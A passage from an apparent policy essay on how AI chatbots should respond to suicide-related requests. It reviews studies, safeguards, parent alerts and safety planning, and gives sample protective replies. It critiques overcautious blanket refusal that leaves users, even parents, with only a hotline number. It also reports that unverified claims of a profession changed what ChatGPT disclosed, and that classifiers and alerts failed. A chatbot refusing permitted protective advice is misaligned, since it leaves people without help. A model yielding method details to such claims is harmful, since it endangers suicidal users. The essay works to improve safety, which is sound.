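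Chatbots' safeguards may also weaken. The psychologist Vaile Wright, of the American Psychological Association, told NPR that chatbots' guardrails can "start to fail", and lawsuits by bereaved families describe prolonged conversations before a death. These accounts are a good reason to investigate, but they do not show how quickly safeguards weaken or whether newer models have the same problem.

Experiments with short conversations give mixed results. Stamatis and colleagues ran scripted multi-turn conversations that sought information about suicide or self-harm, and all the models kept to their limits almost every time, but the test had only one scenario for each topic. In another test, adding one sentence raised the share of harmful replies about suicide and self-harm from 0.4% to 10% for Ash and from 12.7% to 58.1% for Kimi K2, but lowered it from 29% to 23% for GPT-5.2. Good results on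 one test may therefore not hold on another test or over months of use.

A long conversation can also make danger easier to recognize. OpenAI told NPR that it trains ChatGPT to detect warning signs that emerge over time. In one conversation that Stamatis and colleagues reviewed, the safety classifier missed indirect references to self-harm, but the chatbot recognized them because the user had explained their meaning earlier. Removing earlier messages from a chatbot's context might prevent some of the weakening, but it would also remove this kind of evidence.

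Safeguards also need to last as long as the crisis. When Ash's classifier confirms a risk, the system monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for five turns or until the session ends, whichever comes first. If someone is suicidal all evening, this closer monitoring could easily end before the crisis does.

### Trusted contacts and alerts to parents

Because users may not act on a referral, in May 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature meant to connect people at risk of suicide with someone they know and can turn to. In September, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported that someone already in crisis could find the feature difficult to set up.

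The feature addresses thwarted belongingness more directly than a helpline number does, because it involves an existing relationship. But the people who need it most may be the least likely to use it. Someone with no close ties may have nobody to name, and someone who feels like a burden may not want to name anyone. A company could reduce the practical difficulty by inviting all users to choose a contact when they open an account, before any crisis.

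OpenAI's protections for teenagers include alerts to parents about dangerous conversations, which it promised when it announced ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's media charity Common Sense Media, raises serious doubts about whether the alerts work. The institute tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alerts arrived. The institute rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18, although some protections, such as the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, held up.

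Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. The two alerts do not imply a detection rate of 2 in 450, because some prompts may not have warranted an alert and one alert might cover several messages. Still, ordinary caution about false alarms does not easily explain why explicit statements about suicide on more than a dozen accounts triggered no alerts.

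Missing alerts are particularly dangerous when the chatbot also refuses to talk. OpenAI said it planned for ChatGPT to avoid discussing suicide with minors while the company contacted their parents. If the chatbot refuses and the alert never arrives, the teenager loses a listener and no parent steps in, since the parents may assume they would have been alerted if something were wrong. Chatterjee (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, also reported that the chatbot still talked to teenagers like a friend, which could make a refusal feel more personal.

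Even a reliable alert could do harm in some families. Among the adults Ajmani and colleagues surveyed, 40% had turned to a chatbot after a distressing event in a relationship, often with someone they would normally have gone to for support. For a teenager in the same position, the alert might go to the parent they have just fought with. Teenagers who expect this may stop telling the chatbot about suicidal thoughts, as some of the therapist's clients threatened to do with her. Evaluations of an alert system should therefore measure how many young people receive help, as well as how many alerts it sends.

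## How a policy should answer different requests

A company has to turn whichever policy it chooses into instructions for particular requests. A chatbot's reply can give information about methods, help the user rehearse an attempt, reassure them that dying would not hurt, or connect them with other people. The table applies the evidence to eight kinds of request. In the last column, "acquired capability" means that the rule depends mainly on Joiner's theory. "Other evidence" means that research on another subject, such as access to means, supports the rule, and "judgement" means that no study bears on it closely.

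| Request | What a reply could add | What a good reply does | What the rule rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts, with no method mentioned | Human contact | Asks about suicide and safety, and helps the user reach someone | Other evidence |
| A request for method information | Information | Declines to give the facts and asks what is happening | Other evidence |
| Whether dying would hurt | Reassurance about pain | Gives no estimate and asks what prompted the question | Acquired capability |
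| The means are at hand | Human contact | Helps put distance between the user and the means | Other evidence |
| Past attempts, or no fear of death | Human contact, or rehearsal if the user retells an attempt | Acts sooner and checks on safety more often | Other evidence for past attempts; acquired capability for lost fear |
| A parent making a home safer | Protective information | Answers the question | Other evidence |
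| A clinician, researcher or novelist | Information | Helps with everything except method information | Judgement alone |
| A long conversation that keeps returning to a plan | Rehearsal | Moves from the plan to the user's present situation and other people | Acquired capability |

A chatbot that refused to discuss the subject would give nearly all of these people, perhaps even the parent, the same crisis line number and then end the conversation. The other two policies are the same for anyone who seems suicidal and differ mainly for professionals and novelists.

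### Disclosures and requests for methods

When a user mentions suicidal thoughts, the chatbot should ask directly about suicide and whether they are safe. The trials of screening questions support this. It should be more careful about asking which method someone would use. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* (Foster, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) advises clinicians to ask young patients this question if they currently have suicidal thoughts, but not to ask it hypothetically if they say they have none. A chatbot could follow the same rule, because a hypothetical question might lead someone to consider a method for the first time.

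It is harder to decide what a chatbot should do when the user turns down a referral. In Nepal and colleagues' scripted conversations, the user declined up to ten times. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after the first. Repeating the recommendation achieved little by itself, since only 2.0% of the 8,818 replies urging the user to seek help included a question about what was stopping them. But the chatbots that stopped sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could make other people seem less necessary.

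A better reply asks what is stopping the person from calling a helpline. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for a workshop of AI companies and mental health specialists, notes that some people avoid helplines because they fear being held in a psychiatric hospital. Repeating the number doesn't address that fear. If the person mentions it, the chatbot can suggest talking to a friend or a family doctor instead. Whether this leads more people to get help is untested.

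Under all three policies, the chatbot withholds method information from a user who seems suicidal. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes a model answer that declines, expresses concern, gives a crisis line and offers to keep listening. The *Model Spec* also treats an ordinary practical question as a warning sign if the user has just described a personal disaster. If that suspicion is wrong, the user gets an unnecessary question about their welfare, which does little harm.

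Even a refusal can reveal information about a method, for example if the chatbot says it is declining because the method is "unreliable", or if it discusses one method but not another. The refusal should therefore be the same whatever method the user names, and the rest of the reply should be about the person.

### Whether dying would hurt

Either answer to this question could do harm, because reassurance could remove the last barrier in Joiner's theory and a warning could steer the user towards another method. A chatbot that withholds method information but keeps talking could reply:

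> I won't answer that, because the answer could put you at risk if you're thinking of hurting yourself. You haven't done anything wrong by asking. Are you thinking about killing yourself, or are you asking for another reason, such as an illness or someone who has died? If it's about you, are you safe right now, and is anyone with you? You can call or text 988 at any time, and I can help you work out what to say.

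The crisis number should match the user's country. The reply gives no hint about pain, and it explains the refusal without blaming the user, as participants in Tang and colleagues' study wanted. It then asks directly about suicide, while acknowledging that the user may have another reason for the question.

The chatbot uses the user's explanation to decide what kind of help to offer, but it never estimates how much a method would hurt, so users can't get an estimate by lying. A grieving user can talk about the death, and the chatbot can suggest asking the doctor who treated their relative. A user with a terminal illness can learn how palliative care controls pain, which is not method information.

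A chatbot that refuses to discuss the subject would give a crisis line number and stop, without finding out what kind of user it was talking to. A chatbot with the most permissive policy might tell a bereaved user that their relative probably did not suffer. That would be kind, but if the user has named the method, the same answer would give a suicidal person the reassurance they wanted about it.

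This rule relies on acquired capability more than most of the others do, and it has little evidence behind it. Nobody has tested whether a chatbot's answer changes how much pain people expect or what they do next. In Forkmann and colleagues' study, patients' answers to questions about pain did not distinguish those who later attempted suicide from those who did not. The argument for the rule is that withholding an estimate of pain does little harm to a curious user, while giving one could remove a barrier that is keeping a suicidal user alive.

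### When the means are at hand

One way clinicians help a person in this position is means-safety counselling, also called lethal means counselling. The clinician and patient discuss which lethal means the patient has access to and plan how to limit that access, usually by storing them outside the home or more securely within it, as *Development of an intervention to incentivize secure firearm storage among veterans* explains.

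The other is safety planning. VA's *Safety Plan Treatment Manual to Reduce Suicide Risk*, written for clinicians who treat US veterans, defines a safety plan as a prioritized written list of coping strategies and sources of support. The widely used Stanley-Brown plan, which Foster and colleagues describe, has six steps:

1. Recognize the warning signs of a crisis.
2. Do something calming or distracting alone, such as taking a walk.
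3. Find company or a place that offers distraction, without having to mention the crisis.
4. Tell a trusted person about the crisis.
5. Contact a professional or a crisis service.
6. Make the surroundings safer.

Clinicians normally go through these steps in order, with a patient who is calm enough to concentrate. If the means are within reach, a chatbot should begin with the surroundings and another person, and leave the rest of the plan until the user is safer. For example:

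> I'm glad you told me. Let's get some distance between you and it first. Is anyone at home, or close enough to come over? If so, could you ask them to take it away and look after it for now? If you're alone, please leave it where it is and go to a neighbour or somewhere with other people. If you might act on this soon, or you've already hurt yourself, call 911 now. You can also call or text 988 on the way. Who could you contact? I'll help you write the message.

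In this reply, the chatbot asks for someone else to move the means, because moving them would bring the user closer to the danger. It does not name the means or ask how the user would use them. Asking for someone else is a matter of judgement, although Foster and colleagues also recommend finding a responsible adult to store the means. The words "for now" reflect the voluntary approach in *The Impact of Lethal Means Counseling on Openness to Out‐of‐Home Firearm Storage*, since people may agree more readily to give something up for a while than for good. The chatbot should then keep asking until the user says they are away from the means or with someone.

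Once the immediate danger has passed, the chatbot can help with the other steps and suggest that the user keep a written copy of the plan. *Safety Planning*, a paper on patients leaving psychiatric hospitals, cites an argument that having the plan at hand reduces the need to solve problems when it is hard to think clearly.

#### How well safety planning works

The evidence for safety plans in adults is encouraging. Foster and colleagues cite a relative risk of 0.57 for suicidal behaviour (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.80). If 10 of every 100 patients would otherwise attempt or die by suicide, about six would do so with a safety plan, with a plausible range of four to eight.

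The best-known study, published in 2018, followed 1,640 emergency patients at five US veterans' hospitals for six months. Patients given a safety plan and follow-up calls were about 45% less likely to engage in suicidal behaviour than those given usual care, and about twice as likely to attend an outpatient mental health appointment. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* correctly describes the study as quasi-experimental, although Foster and colleagues call it a randomized trial. Because it was not randomized, other differences between the groups could explain some of the benefit.

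Follow-up calls may matter as much as the safety plan. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations* reviews research in which safety planning appeared to work better with follow-up and coordinated care than alone. A chatbot that helps a user write a plan and never mentions it again is offering the weaker form of support. It could ask permission to check in the next day, or encourage the user to share the plan with someone who will check in.

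Nobody has established how means-safety counselling affects suicide rates when clinicians offer it alone. But research on barriers and gun laws shows that distance from the means can save lives, and Anestis and colleagues regard reducing access as a way to lower capability directly. The rule would be justified even if Joiner were wrong about fear and pain.

Ending the conversation also seems most dangerous here, because it could leave a person alone with the means. The strongest counterargument is that the company should bring in a human immediately, which would be better than a chatbot's advice if it happened reliably. But at the start of 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that connected suicidal users directly to human support. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, launched that May, helps only people who have set it up. Until every user has such a connection, the chatbot should keep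 talking while it directs the user to emergency help.

### Whether signs of capability should change the reply

A chatbot should act more urgently when a user says they have attempted suicide before or that death no longer frightens them. In Joiner's theory, both are signs of acquired capability. The chatbot doesn't need to withhold more method information from these users, because a good policy already withholds it from everyone who may be suicidal.

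A past suicide attempt is a stronger reason for urgency than a loss of fear. Van Orden and colleagues list previous suicidal behaviour among the most reliable and powerful predictors of later attempts and deaths, and several past attempts are an especially strong sign. Past attempts would be useful predictors even if the theory were wrong about why. Most chatbots don't have a user's medical history, so they have to ask about past attempts. Fearlessness has predicted attempts poorly, but if someone says they feel able to attempt suicide, a chatbot should still promptly ask whether they intend to.

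A chatbot could respond more urgently by asking about immediate danger first, leaving out general coping advice, and returning to the subject if the user changes it. The chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested did some of this. After the user changed the topic, the odds that a chatbot recommended help again were about ten times as high if the user had disclosed intent to act as if they had disclosed a passive wish to be dead. But the chatbots persisted through only 1.26 more refusals on average when the user had disclosed intent, and the choice of chatbot made more difference than the seriousness of the disclosure.

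A user who describes a past attempt at length may be rehearsing it, so the chatbot should not ask for details. It can ask what helped them get through that crisis, and whether the same person or place could help now. Clinicians also review earlier crises when they draw up a safety plan. If a user says they are calm about death, the chatbot should not try to frighten them or praise their calmness.

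Developers also need to tell the chatbot what to do with these signs. Goel and colleagues found that labelling a post with the theory's factors did not make replies safer, while a clinicians' protocol did. The chatbot should never relax its rules when it sees no such signs, because even a fairly accurate flag would miss many people who go on to attempt suicide.

### Parents, professionals and novelists

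A parent who asks how to make a home safer should get a practical answer. The physician Ateev Mehrotra, who helped test how chatbots answer questions about suicide, told FOX 29 in *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions* that researchers do not want a rule such as "Anything with the word suicide, don't answer the question", which he said cautious lawyers might favour. According to *Improving Pediatric Emergency Department Lethal Means Safety Documentation Rates for Adolescents*, the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends means-safety counselling at every emergency mental health visit, so a chatbot that refused would withhold advice that doctors are supposed to volunteer.

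The answer can recommend locking up medicines or discarding those no longer needed, and storing firearms outside the home or locked and unloaded, with the ammunition locked separately. It should also warn that hiding things is not enough. In one study that Foster and colleagues cite, some caregivers thought their children did not know where the household guns were, but 40% of those children knew. The chatbot doesn't need to rank the items or explain what makes each one dangerous. If the person asking is actually a suicidal teenager posing as a parent, they will have learned little except how adults make homes safer.

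#### Claims that nobody can check

Clinicians, researchers and novelists are harder cases because some have good reasons to ask for facts that would be dangerous to others. Most of their work does not require those facts. A chatbot can help a clinician with warning signs and treatment, or a researcher with study design and trends. It can help a novelist write about a character's state of mind, the people left behind, and a death that happens off the page. The dispute is over detail that would help someone choose or carry out a method.

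An unverified claim to be a professional is some evidence about who is asking. Suppose 20 of every 100 people who ask a detailed question are suicidal. If two of those 20 claim to be professionals, and 32 of the other 80 do, then two of the 34 people making the claim are suicidal, or about 6%. That is much lower than 20%, but far above the threshold in the earlier example, where answering was worthwhile only if fewer than one in 501 people asking were suicidal.

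The claim would also become less useful once people learned that it worked. If ten of the 20 suicidal users made the claim, they would account for ten of 42 claims, or 24%. This is realistic, since The Standard reported in August 2025 on tests in which giving an unverified reason for asking changed what ChatGPT disclosed. Checking credentials would solve only part of the problem, because a real doctor or novelist may also be suicidal.

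A user's claim about their profession should therefore not lead a public chatbot to release method information. The October 2025 Model Spec has a similar rule for restricted and sensitive content. It makes an exception for transforming text that the user supplies, such as translating it, but says that a research purpose does not justify adding new disallowed material. Professionals who need more can use reference works or a tool that their hospital or university provides and supervises.

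This rule is based only on judgement. The numbers above are invented, and no study has measured how many people who claim a profession are suicidal. The rule will inconvenience some honest users, and a company should tell them so plainly, without implying that they are lying.

### Long conversations that return to a plan

If the theory is right about mental practice, a chatbot that goes through the same plan with a user night after night could reduce the user's fear of it. The chatbot should therefore stop helping to develop the scene, say that the conversation keeps coming back to it, and ask what has happened today and who else knows.

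The October 2025 Model Spec keeps the instruction that the Raines object to, never to "change or quit the conversation" when someone discusses their mental health. Read strictly, that could keep a chatbot in the kind of exchange it ought to leave. A more sensible reading is that the chatbot should not change the subject to avoid the user's distress. It can stop discussing the details of a plan and still talk about why the person wants to die.

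The chatbot also has to bring up safety and outside help again later, since a user who changes the subject may still be in danger. The models in Nepal and colleagues' study often did one without the other. After the user changed the subject to medieval history, Gemini 3.7 Flash recommended help again in 99.3% of conversations but asked about safety in 0.7% of replies. Before the change of subject, the four Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply after a refusal but rarely recommended help.

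According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, ChatGPT suggests taking a break during very long sessions. A break helps a suicidal user only if it leads to contact with another person. Someone who closes the app and sits alone may continue rehearsing suicide without the chatbot.

Refusing to discuss the subject would most reliably prevent users from rehearsing a plan with the chatbot, which is the best argument for refusing. The most permissive policy would let a user rehearse their own plan by presenting it as a story. If the character's life closely resembles the user's, or the user wants to write only the death, the chatbot should treat the plan as real and ask about it. No study has identified a safe limit on how often a user can return to a plan, so deciding when it is too often is a judgement.

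### Whether minors need different rules

Several organizations want stricter rules for young people. The Jed Foundation, a US charity that works to prevent suicide among young people, says in its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* that AI must not share information about methods of self-harm or engage in role play or hypotheticals that involve them. It wants systems to interrupt and redirect the user to real-world help every time. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) calls for extra care when discussing suicide with users aged 13 to 17. This is less strict than Altman's plan, three months earlier, to train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide with them at all.

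The case for involving an adult is stronger when the person is young. Parents can supervise their children and lock away dangerous items, and safety planning for adolescents usually includes a caregiver. In one trial that Foster and colleagues describe, 92% of young patients received follow-up care after a family crisis session that included a safety plan, compared with 76% after usual care.

A chatbot should not assume that a safety plan that helps adults will also help a teenager. Albaum, Irwin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents*, found ten studies with 1,002 participants and could combine the results of five. Safety planning was not associated with fewer suicidal thoughts, fewer attempts or fewer returns to hospital. The studies had between 36 and 250 participants and a moderate to high risk of bias, so they could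 have missed a real benefit. Still, these findings give a company no reason to treat a safety plan written with a chatbot as enough help for a teenager.

How a referral is made may also matter for adolescents with depression and anxiety. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which a "warm handoff", where one helper connects the patient directly to the next, worked significantly better than an electronic referral. A chatbot comes closer to a warm handoff if it keeps talking until an adult has joined the teenager than if it gives a phone number and stops.

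A chatbot should therefore follow stricter content rules with minors and involve an adult sooner, while still talking with them as readily as it would with adults. It should make no exceptions for fiction or schoolwork that involves methods. It should help the teenager choose which adult to involve, who could be a teacher or coach if a parent is part of the problem. It should explain beforehand when the company might alert a parent, as clinicians explain the limits of confidentiality. These rules rest mostly on judgement, because the evidence on adolescents is weak and none of it comes from studies of chatbots.

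Age is also hard to verify. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it would use a model to predict users' ages and apply the under-18 rules whenever it was unsure. An adult mistakenly placed under those rules would only be inconvenienced if the rules removed a few exceptions, but could be cut off during a crisis if the chatbot refused to discuss suicide. A company therefore has more reason to let minors discuss suicide when it is less certain of users' ages.
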